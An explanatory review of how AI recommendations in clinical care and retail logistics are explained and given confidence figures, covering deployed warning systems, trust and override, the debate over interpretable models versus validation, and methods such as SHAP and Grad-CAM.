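# Explainability and confidence reporting for AI recommendations in clinical and logistics decisions

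## What kinds of AI recommendation do clinicians and planners receive?

An AI recommendation is a judgement or action that a computer system proposes and a person can accept, change or reject. Hospital staff receive recommendations about diagnoses, treatments and which patients to check first. Planners in retail and transport receive them about stock orders, delivery routes and staff rosters. The decision-maker, the person who acts on the recommendation, usually did not help build the system but still has to answer for the result. A decision is defensible when the decision-maker can give other people adequate grounds for following the recommendation or going against it.

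A recommendation can come with two kinds of information that help with this. An explanation is information about why the system produced its output, for instance that a patient's breathing rate has climbed since the morning. A confidence figure is the system's stated certainty about its output. It may be a probability ("30% risk"), a range ("40 to 60 units") or a grade ("high risk"). The type of system affects a good deal what an explanation or confidence figure can contain.

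### Predictive models, optimisers and language models

A predictive model takes what people have recorded about a case and estimates something they do not yet know. Risk scores, classifications of X-ray images and demand forecasts all come from predictive models. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built one for hospital wards. It turns 97 inputs, among them age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' records, into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The score looks like a percentage and isn't one. The high-risk threshold is 97, and when the team tested the model on past admissions to 21 hospitals, only 14.2% of the scores at or above that threshold preceded a death or a transfer within a day. (Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities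 and observed frequencies, is a property that developers have to check separately.)

Someone gives an optimiser an objective, such as the lowest cost or the most goods shipped, and constraints, such as truck capacity or legal working hours, and it searches for the plan that does best on the objective within those constraints. Its inputs often include forecasts. *OM Forum—Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a 2026 statement by 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, describes forecasting and then optimising as widely adopted, and warns that a better forecast need not give a proportionally better plan. If a product ships in cases of 24, it hardly matters whether the forecast is 63.5 units or 65.3. In other cases, a small forecast error can lead to a very different plan. The clothing retailer Zara was an early large user of optimisation. According to *Zara Uses Operations Research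 to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process*, a model set the shipments from two central warehouses to 1,500 stores, and increased sales by an estimated 3–4% in a controlled field experiment.

A large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, can write a diagnosis or an order proposal in ordinary language and give reasons in the same reply. The 42 contributors see questioning an optimiser as the main use of LLMs for planners. A planner can ask why a plan came out as it did, or what a late supplier would change, without waiting for a data science team. The contributors also note that LLMs sometimes make confident suggestions that leave out a key constraint, and that the same question can produce different answers. An agent is a larger system that may use an LLM to plan steps, call other software and take actions. *Flowr* (2026) describes a set of agents for supermarket chains, one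 of which drafts the stock allocation for each outlet, the delivery sequence and the truck schedule, work that coordinators used to do in spreadsheets. A person approves the draft before the warehouse receives instructions.

### From a patient's chart to an alert

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, an early-warning system on the general internal medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Every hour, a script pulls each patient's age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs. It averages the readings over six-hour windows, fills in missing values with the last recorded ones, and trims extreme values, because the training records included errors such as a body temperature of 6,932 °C. One model scores each window, and a second uses how that score has changed since admission to place the patient in a low, medium or high risk group.

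Clinicians told the developers that they could accept about two false alerts for each true one, and the team set the threshold for "high" so that 40% of alerted patients would go on to deteriorate. In the first 19 months of live use, the share was 27%, counting deaths and transfers to intensive care, a step-up unit or palliative care.

When a result is high-risk, the system sends a message to the phones of the medical team and the nurse in charge. That nurse also gets an email twice a day with every patient's risk group, and uses it to match experienced nurses with the patients at greatest risk. After an alert, the system sends no more alerts about that patient for 48 hours. It generated an average of 2.6 alerts a day for a ward of about 84 patients.

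The alert recommends closer attention, and staff decide what that means for each patient. The hospital's protocol calls for vital signs every four hours, which a physician has to order and a nurse has to take. In the first months, about 65% of alerted patients had at least four sets taken in the following day, and by early 2022 this had risen to 74%. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a later 26% reduction in that risk. It is hard to say how much of this reduction is due to the model, since the intervention also included phone messages, nurse assignments and the protocol. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of randomised trials, likewise notes that the effect of such systems may depend on the whole path from data to response, not just the algorithm's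 accuracy.

CONCERN, a related early warning system, puts a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. The colour is a coarse confidence figure, and a double click opens a screen with details of the prediction. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to work with or without the system. Across 60,893 hospital stays, patients in units with CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death than patients in units without it. They also had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, possibly because staff recognised their deterioration earlier.

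### From store orders to a dispatch plan

In logistics, one daily question is how much stock each store should receive. *A Real-Time Scalable Heuristic DSS Framework for Capacity-Constrained Retail Allocation* (Sökel, 2026) describes a system that a large retailer adopted in January 2026 for three warehouses and 772 stores. Each waiting order has a volume and a business priority. Each store has a limit on what it can take in that day, and some product categories have their own limit on each delivery route.

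The planner ticks the warehouses to use and drags them into order of preference. The program then drops every order that comes from an unselected warehouse or that the store cannot receive. It sorts the rest by warehouse rank, then priority, then volume, and works down the list, accepting each order that still fits. Suppose a store can take 100 units of volume and its sorted orders are for 60, 50 and 30 units. The program accepts the 60, skips the 50 because the total would reach 110, and accepts the 30. The accepted orders form the dispatch plan.

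Working down a list is a shortcut that always produces a plan within the limits, though it may not be the best one. An exact optimiser would compare combinations of orders across the whole network, which Sökel considers too slow for daily use at this scale. After the launch, the ratio of goods shipped to goods ordered rose from 54.1% to 67.8%. The season may account for some of the gain, because the earlier period ran from June to December and the later one from January to April, with no comparison group of stores.

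Sökel's planner has most influence before the calculation, while the store manager in *An intelligent fashion replenishment system based on data analytics and experts judgement* (2019) acts between two automated steps. Each week the system gives every store a budget and suggests which items and sizes to order and which to give up. The manager has a fixed time to change the list within the budget. An optimiser then divides the available stock among all the requests, weighing the chance of a sale against the cost of moving the goods, so a store may receive fewer items than its manager requested.

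### Trust, reliance and override

Reliance is whether a person follows a recommendation. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Trust is an attitude, which *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) defines as a willingness to accept vulnerability based on what one expects from the system. Of the 57 studies in that review that measured trust, 41 used self-reports and 17 looked at behaviour, with some doing both.

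Over-reliance means following wrong recommendations, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. A physician who dismisses a CHARTwatch alert about a patient who then collapses has under-relied. Over-reliance on CHARTwatch is a little harder to spot. Acting on a false alert leads to an extra round of vital signs, which the clinicians had agreed to accept. Over-reliance is more dangerous when a nurse relaxes because no alert has come, since only 56% of the patients who deteriorated had ever reached the high-risk group.

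Overrides are common, and an override may be a mistake or a correction. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 item-store combinations in a supermarket chain, where managers consistently changed the software's recommended orders. They might do so because they think the recommendations are poor, or because the software minimises cost while the company rewards them for something else.

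A field experiment at a large fashion company suggests that people who feel at ease with a system do not always follow it more. Employees who decided how much stock to send to each store worked with two algorithms, one with explicit rules they could trace and one they could not interpret. They accepted fewer suggestions from the traceable one, at least where they perceived a lot of uncertainty. The researchers, quoted by MIT Sloan, explain that the employees believed they understood its inner workings, so they often overruled it. Feeling that one understands a system is only part of trusting it, but a questionnaire about understanding would probably have led to the wrong prediction about which algorithm employees would follow.

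People can also rely on AI advice more than they trust it. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* cites experiments in which managers were more likely to blame staff for rejecting AI advice, even when the staff were right. Such blame gives employees a reason to follow a system they doubt. In healthcare, nobody can yet say how often reliance and trust differ, or which is greater when they do, because studies measure trust in too many different ways, according to Strong and colleagues.

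### What differs between a ward and a warehouse

Clinicians soon learn whether a patient flagged by a deterioration alert gets worse. At its high-risk threshold, eCARTv5 gave a median of five hours' notice. But a patient who is treated in time and stays well looks the same in the records as a false alarm. Diagnoses are harder to check. A suspected tumour may be confirmed or ruled out only if somebody orders a biopsy, so clinicians learn little about the suspicions they dismissed. Retailers have sales figures by the next day, but these leave out customers who found an empty shelf.

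The number of decisions differs even more. At St. Michael's, each of the ward's seven medical teams received on average about one alert every three days. Sökel's retailer handled 212,278 order lines over 262 days, or about 810 a day. A physician can think about every alert but sees too few to learn from experience how good the system is, while the planner has plenty of cases to learn from but no time to look at most of them.

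A bad clinical decision harms a patient, who did not choose the system and may die from the mistake. A bad logistics decision mostly costs the company that bought the software, through lost sales or stock that a store has no room for. But a bad roster harms the employees who have to work it, and a misallocated shipment in disaster relief can lead to deaths.

In both settings, people know things that the system does not. Nurses notice that a patient has gone pale or is slightly less sharp than yesterday, or that blood pressure recovers slowly after they turn the patient over. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that clinicians often see such signs before a warning score changes, and that commonly used scores often detect fewer than 25% of events. But bedside judgement is not always better. *P-WIN deployment* compared a machine-learning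 alert with staff huddles in a children's intensive care unit in early 2026. The alert caught 73% of 99 critical events between one and 24 hours ahead, while the huddles caught 23%. CONCERN captures some of what nurses know by using their worry as data. Its risk score reflects when nurses check a patient more often and write more notes.

Store managers have information that the scheduling software lacks, such as what a new hire can handle and which of the software's constraints are real. Many of their final schedules violate the worker availability recorded in the system. In the research that *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* draws on, managers' overrides correlate with higher labour productivity, but this may be because better managers override more.

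### How widely hospitals and supply chains use these tools

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers from 2,203 US hospitals and found that 81% used some form of AI in 2025. The most common use that yields a recommendation was predicting the course or risks of inpatients, at 70%. The figures were 55% for help with reading medical images, 53% for scheduling and 41% for treatment recommendations. Generative AI, which includes LLMs, was used by 77% of hospitals, but mostly to write up notes from recorded consultations. The survey counts hospitals rather than clinicians, so a hospital may be counted as using AI even if only one department does.

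The evidence for supply chains is less solid. The trade association MHI and the consultancy Deloitte surveyed more than 500 supply chain leaders in December 2025 (MHI Solutions, *Rewiring the Supply Chain for What's Next*, 2026), and 71% said AI was disrupting supply chains (MHI, 2026). That figure reflects opinion more than use. The trade magazine Food Logistics reports from the same survey that 11% of organisations have AI agents in production and 42% are still working out a strategy. Scheduling software is much more widely used. Most large retailers plan their staffing with it, and their store managers frequently change the schedules it produces.

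## What makes a recommendation explainable and defensible?

People use "explainable" in at least four senses. The first is that a person can see how the model works in general. Sökel's allocation program meets this standard, since a planner could follow its rules with pencil and paper. The second is that a person can find out why the model gave a particular output, such as which readings pushed a patient's risk score over the threshold. The third is that a person can check the output against their own knowledge. A nurse who gets a CHARTwatch alert can look at the patient without knowing anything about the model. The fourth is that the decision-maker can justify the decision to somebody else, such as a patient's family or the manager of a store that received no stock.

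A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. A planner may know that Sökel's program left out a store's order because it would have exceeded the store's limit, yet be unable to tell the store manager why the order had such a low priority. Existing terms don't do much to distinguish these abilities. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* uses "interpretability" for how clear a model's inner functioning is, and "explainability" for methods that give physicians explanations they can understand. But Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, point out that researchers have no consensus on these terms.

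An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how its inputs lead to its output. A black box is a model that is too complicated to follow in this way, or that its owner keeps secret. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that developers can apply to a black box after it has given its output.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of how much the two can differ. Researchers noticed that their neural network was using the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. Staff often bring portable machines to patients who are too ill to leave their beds, so the word is a clue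 to how sick someone is, although it has nothing to do with what the lungs look like.

Suppose a network reports pneumonia because the image contains the word "portable", but a post-hoc explanation points to a cloudy area in the left lung. A radiologist may well find this convincing. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because it doesn't give the network's actual reason. An explanation that cited the word would be faithful. No radiologist would accept the word as a reason to diagnose pneumonia, but this explanation would be far more useful because it would warn the radiologist not to rely on the output.

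An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs well without being faithful. Rudin describes models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in Rudin's data, but not race itself. A rule about race could therefore match many of the predictions while describing a calculation that the model never performs. Plausible explanations are also easy to produce. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, mention a study in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models.

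### The four NIST principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both properties in its own scheme, which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output, or for the process behind it. They may be wrong or incomprehensible and still satisfy this principle.
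- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at its output. This is essentially faithfulness.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions that its designers intended, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. The "portable" explanation accurately describes how the model reached a bad diagnosis. Accuracy can also make an explanation less meaningful, since a complete description of a model may be useless to most of its users. Phillips and colleagues give the example of the official alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out why forecasters expect a tornado but gets people to shelter quickly. A phone message about a deteriorating patient has to make a similar compromise.

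A system can reach its knowledge limits in two ways. Someone may give a bird classifier a photo of an apple, or a photo of a bird that is too blurry to identify. In stock planning, the equivalents are a product unlike anything the company has sold before and a familiar product whose sales vary too much for a useful forecast. In either case, the system should withhold its answer and explain why.

In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could explain itself in a two-way conversation and ask questions back. LLMs can now do this. Their fluent answers are usually easy to understand, but that only helps with the principle of meaningfulness and doesn't make the answers faithful.

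The four principles apply to a system and its explanations, not to how people use the system after deployment. A physician could use a system that satisfies all four and still make an indefensible decision, for example by ignoring a warning that the case is outside the system's limits.

### What a defence consists of

To defend following a recommendation, a decision-maker first needs evidence that the system performs well at the task. Hatherley and colleagues suggest providing information about the system's reliability, training data, strengths and weaknesses, and the unusual cases in which it is known to fail. They also favour "institutional explanations", which cover why people should trust the company, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the system's future users. Evidence about outcomes, such as the CONCERN trial's figures on deaths, is even better.

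Good average performance is not much use if the case at hand is unlike the ones in the test. Rudin notes that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when a hospital gets new X-ray equipment. So the decision-maker also needs evidence that the developers tested similar cases, which means knowing which patients, wards, products or seasons the tests covered.

Defending a recommendation also requires reasons specific to the case. An explanation may supply some of them, but people have to supply the others. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, imagines a patient, Hannah, who would hate a certain treatment because it would stop her from doing something she cares about. No amount of accuracy in the system can settle what Hannah should do. What the system left out also matters. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk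 of re-arrest, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know this.

The system's stated uncertainty affects what a reasonable person would do next. A physician might order another test at a 55% probability of disease and start treatment at 97%. The physician can cite these percentages to defend the decision only if they are calibrated.

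The last part is a record of what the decision-maker considered. It should identify the version of the model and the dates of the data, and the decision-maker should write it before the outcome is known, because people are good at finding respectable reasons afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a new system "for lack of budget" but is really worried about their own role. Lack of budget may still be a good justification, but it is a poor guide to what the manager will do when there is money. In logistics, a full record of every decision is not feasible, but a planner could perhaps note reasons for overrides and unusually large orders.

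### Wrong advice followed, right advice rejected

Suppose a physician sends a coughing patient home because an AI system puts the probability of pneumonia at 3%, and two days later the patient returns with pneumonia. If the figure is calibrated, about three in every hundred patients with this score have pneumonia, so the outcome alone doesn't make the decision a bad one. The physician can defend the decision by citing tests of the system on similar adults, the patient's normal oxygen level and clear chest, and a note from the first visit that the patient should return if breathing became harder.

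Suppose the hospital had replaced its X-ray machine the week before, and nobody had tested the system on the new images. The system's past performance would then lend little support to the decision, however convincing the explanation looked. The decision would be just as hard to defend if the physician had heard crackling in the lungs and ignored it.

A planner's decision to reject a recommendation can be defensible even if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose the system recommends sending 400 cases of soft drinks to a store, with a range of 350 to 450. The planner sends 250 because the city has announced that it will close the road outside the store that week. The city then postpones the closure, and the store sells out. The override is still defensible because the planner had relevant information that the system lacked, other people could check it, and it was a good reason to go well below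 the range.

A planner who sent 250 because 400 "felt high" would have a much weaker case, unless the company had figures showing that this planner's hunches usually beat the forecast. Anyone who overrides a tested system should have some evidence that their own judgement is good. Managers tend to blame people for rejecting AI advice, so they may blame the planner even if the defence is sound.

### Should high-stakes models be interpretable?

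Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Rudin says that complicated and simple models often show no significant difference in performance on structured data, such as a table of ages, test results and past events, although many researchers assume that a model has to be complicated to perform well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Interpreting the results brought larger gains, because the team could find and correct problems in the data. In Broward County, Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

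Rudin's second premise is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every respect, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

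Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If staff enter 130 factors and get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are.

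Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without replicating the model's reasoning. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and others rely on these explanations anyway. Scientists also learn a lot from models that are strictly false, such as the ideal gas law, which is Holm's example. In one experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs.

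This reply shows that an unfaithful explanation can still have value, but the comparison with physics is a bit generous. Physicists know when the gas law is inaccurate, whereas a clinician looking at a heat map usually can't tell whether it is misleading in that case. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models.

Rudin's premise about accuracy seems stronger the more structured the data are, as with ward risk scores and many demand forecasts. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages with images, though developers can build some interpretability into those models too. The argument also predates LLMs that write diagnoses, and nobody has an interpretable model that does the same job. Rudin's rule wouldn't forbid a black box for that job, since it applies only where an equally good alternative exists.

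Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share many of Rudin's doubts about explanations but draw a different conclusion. In a 2021 article that Holm discusses, they argue that clinicians should rely on validation. One of their reasons is the "interpretability gap". For example, a heat map of a lung shows which area mattered to the model, but not what about that area mattered. Clinicians have to infer the rest, and are likely to assume that the model picked up on whatever they would have noticed themselves. Explanations may also have little to do with how the model produced its output. On this view, they may help developers improve a system but can't justify relying on an individual output. Rigorous testing in many different populations can, if it shows that patients do better and that the system doesn't disproportionately harm marginalised groups.

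This objection depends partly on how good the explanations are. Holm suggests adding text to a heat map to say which features mattered, which would narrow the gap if the text is faithful. But explanation methods haven't yet improved enough to remove the objection. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still finds them unstable, of limited fidelity and insufficiently validated in clinical use.

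Medicine routinely relies on validation alone. Holm notes that defenders of validation, among them the philosopher Alex John London, compare black-box AI to drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Physicians prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London adds that clinicians' own judgements are often opaque, and that convincing theories have harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed it was false. London argues that testing whether a system works at a specific task matters more than knowing why it works, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths.

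Holm argues that validation may sometimes be enough, but not when physician and patient are supposed to decide together. If an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, the physician can tell her that the system is accurate and what the side effects are, but not why this treatment is more likely to go well than the alternatives. That is a serious gap, but outcome data can help fill it even without an explanation of the model. A physician can't tell a patient how lithium works either, but can describe how patients on lithium fared compared with others. Trials comparing the recommended operation with the alternatives would give the breast cancer patient much of what she needs to know.

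The comparison with drugs is also weak because a pill is the same in every hospital, while a model's performance depends on local equipment and records. A good result in one hospital is therefore less reassuring elsewhere. An explanation can occasionally reveal a problem. Rudin, who generally argues against relying on post-hoc explanations, says that even one of these would have exposed the "portable" problem. But Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations could fail to reveal such spurious patterns.

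How much the system does by itself also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When a person can reject the recommendation and the data are structured, it seems hard to object to Rudin's weaker proposal that developers should at least try an interpretable model and publish the result. If no interpretable model is good enough, a defence has to rest mainly on validation.

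### What clinicians say they want

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 57 clinicians at one health system in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. Of these, 79% agreed that understanding AI outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. However, it is easy to support transparency when not asked what one would give up for it, and 61% of the respondents had never used AI in clinical practice. They rated not disrupting their work as the most important factor in introducing a system, at 4.47 out of 5.

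The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid for some patients with infections. Seven preferred a version with a fuller rationale and a link to the study behind it. That version offered largely evidence that the treatment works, which is closer to what Ghassemi and London ask for than an account of the model's calculations would be. This fits an argument in *To explain or not to explain* that health professionals care more about using information from trustworthy sources than about fully understanding how it was produced. But the alerts differed in several ways, so the link may not be why clinicians preferred that version. Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. Leaving out the mention may make the alert more welcome, but clinicians who don't know that AI was involved can't ask how well it performed.

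Kelly and colleagues showed psychologists at a Danish online clinic a model that uses questionnaires to estimate which of four treatments suits a patient. The psychologists liked seeing how uncertain each estimate was and which of the patient's answers counted for and against it. They also asked for continuing evaluation data, and they trusted the model only for low-risk uses such as screening before an interview.

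In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction about heart failure. Most preferred a chart showing how much each laboratory value contributed to the prediction, and they found a short if-then rule too superficial. Haas and colleagues see explanations as a way for clinicians to compare a model's reasoning with their own expertise. This comparison can catch an absurd prediction, but it would miss a plausible explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

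Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care professionals who had tried a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. Several participants wanted to use the explanation to decide what to do. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from not being able to get around, that was the problem to fix first. Reading the explanation this way is risky because such explanations show correlations, which clinicians may mistake for causes, as *To explain or not to explain* warns. Arranging transport may be a good idea, but the model's figure doesn't establish that it would halve the risk.

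Wu and colleagues also report that participants mainly wanted an explanation when the system disagreed with them. The evidence they quote is from one clinician, who would click to find out why a patient was "high risk" if their own impression was moderate or low, but probably wouldn't bother if the two matched. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means that when the clinician and the system make the same mistake, the clinician is unlikely to look at the explanation.

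## How are a clinical model's predictions explained, and are the explanations true to the model?

A physician who asks why a patient's risk is high may want to know which readings raised it, where in the X-ray the model found something, which earlier patients looked similar, or what would have to be different for the alert not to go off. Each explanation method addresses one of these questions, but most can also produce a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model.

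### Scores that people can add up

Some models need no separate explanation. British hospitals use NEWS2, an early warning score in which a nurse gives points for abnormal vital signs and adds them up. A breathing rate of 26 scores 3 points, a pulse of 115 scores 2, and a systolic blood pressure of 98 scores another 2. If everything else is normal, the total is 7, which calls for an emergency assessment. The chart the nurse fills in is the whole model, so the explanation must be faithful. The chart doesn't explain why a pulse of 115 is worth 2 points, but the nurse can see exactly what the score leaves out.

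*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* lists decision trees and logistic regression among the inherently transparent models. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A person can follow either kind if it is small. A regression with 97 inputs can be inspected as fully as one with five, but it is too long to work through at the bedside.

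Many clinicians still work with simple tools. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Eleven had used computer tools for clinical decisions, none of which used AI, and the other three worked with paper charts.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

For models too complicated to calculate by hand, developers often use feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule from game theory that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

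Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. For one patient, the estimate is 10% with neither input known, 30% with lactate alone, 20% with blood pressure alone and 50% with both. Together, the two readings raise the estimated risk by 40 percentage points, which SHAP divides between them.

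How much an input adds depends on what the model already knows, so SHAP tries every order and takes the average:

| Order | Lactate adds | Blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 20 points (30% to 50%) |
| Blood pressure first | 30 points (20% to 50%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 25 points | 15 points |

The shares of 25 and 15 points sum to the 40-point rise. On their own, the readings would have added only 20 and 10 points. The other 10 points come from their combination, and SHAP splits them equally between the readings. The clinician can't see this from the result.

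The general formula, which *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* applies to real sepsis models, is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that doesn't include input *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's prediction using only that group. The term in square brackets is how much the prediction changes when input *i* is added to the group. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before *i*. With two inputs, each fraction is one half, so lactate's contribution is ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 25.

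A model with 97 inputs, like eCARTv5, has more than 10²⁹ groups of inputs to go through. Some types of model have shortcuts, and for the rest the software estimates the shares from a sample of these groups. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, which predicts whether patients in septic shock will stabilise, used 100 past records drawn at random. The 10% in the example is therefore an average prediction for some comparison group, and the shares depend on who is in it. A lactate level that stands out among ward patients may be ordinary in intensive care, so it would get less credit if the comparison group were intensive care patients, even with the same model and patient.

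The clinician usually sees a bar for each input, pointing one way if the input raised the predicted risk and the other way if it lowered it. A waterfall plot arranges the bars as steps, here from 10% to 35% and then to 50%. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* uses such plots for three individual patients with bleeding in the brain. Researchers also combine each input's contributions across many patients to describe the model as a whole. *Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy*, about a clotting disorder that sepsis can cause, reports that lactate of 2.22 mmol/L or more pushed the model towards predicting the disorder. At that level, lactate switches from lowering the predicted risk to raising it, which doesn't make it a threshold for starting treatment.

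A related method, LIME, makes many small changes to one patient's data, records each new prediction, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights describe how the complicated model behaves for very similar patients.

### What a share of the credit does not show

The explanation gives lactate 25 points, but without a lactate reading the model's estimate would fall by 30 points, from 50% to 20%. Neither figure shows how much bringing lactate down to normal would reduce the patient's risk, because the model learned from records which patients got worse, not what happens when somebody intervenes. High lactate is largely a sign that tissues lack oxygen, so a treatment that only removed lactate from the blood would lower the model's estimate more than the patient's actual risk.

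Researchers who use SHAP in medicine often say that it doesn't show what causes an outcome. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* presents models that predict the chance of a live birth after fertility treatment. It warns that a large contribution from embryo quality to a prediction isn't evidence that improving the embryo would change the outcome. It also recommends using the explanations to counsel patients. That seems hard to reconcile with the warning, because a patient who hears that embryo quality accounts for much of her predicted chance is likely to see it as something to work on.

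A small share doesn't show that an input is unimportant either, because SHAP may split the credit between two inputs that usually rise and fall together. If the sepsis model also included blood acidity, which often changes along with lactate, lactate could drop several places in the ranking and still be just as informative. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* advises caution about such rankings for this reason.

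### Heat maps on images

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is a common way to make a heat map. A network that classifies X-rays turns the image into a stack of coarse grids, each recording where a certain kind of pattern appears, such as a hazy edge. Grad-CAM takes the grids from one of the network's last layers and calculates how much the "pneumonia" score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. It uses that change to weight each grid, adds up the weighted grids and drops the negative values. It then stretches the result over the X-ray, usually with red for the areas that contributed most.

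The Grad-CAM grid is often only seven by seven cells, so each cell covers about 2% of the picture. A small tumour may take up a fraction of a cell, but the software blends the colours, so the map looks more precise than it is. Because Grad-CAM drops the negative values, the map also leaves out whatever counted against pneumonia, which a radiologist would want to know in a borderline case.

Concept-based explanations are meant to be easier to interpret than heat maps. They list features that a radiologist would recognise, such as an irregular border, and show how much each contributed to the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI, and excluded another 90 articles because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. In the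 51 studies, heat maps and other attributions improved clinicians' opinion of a system more often than they appeared to improve clinicians' decisions.

### Similar cases and counterfactuals

Another kind of explanation shows past patients whom the model treats as similar. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and software searches for earlier images with the closest lists. A dermatologist might see a new skin lesion beside five earlier ones with their biopsy results. Physicians often reason from earlier cases, and they can judge the resemblance for themselves.

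How faithfully similar cases explain a prediction depends on how the model works. Some models make predictions by comparing the new case with stored ones, so the stored cases are the basis for the prediction. But if software looks up the cases after an ordinary network has made its prediction, the resemblance the physician sees may not be what the network used. For Rudin's network, which relied on the word "portable", the software would probably have retrieved other portable X-rays. A radiologist would have seen five patients with cloudy lungs and assumed the cloudiness was the reason for the prediction.

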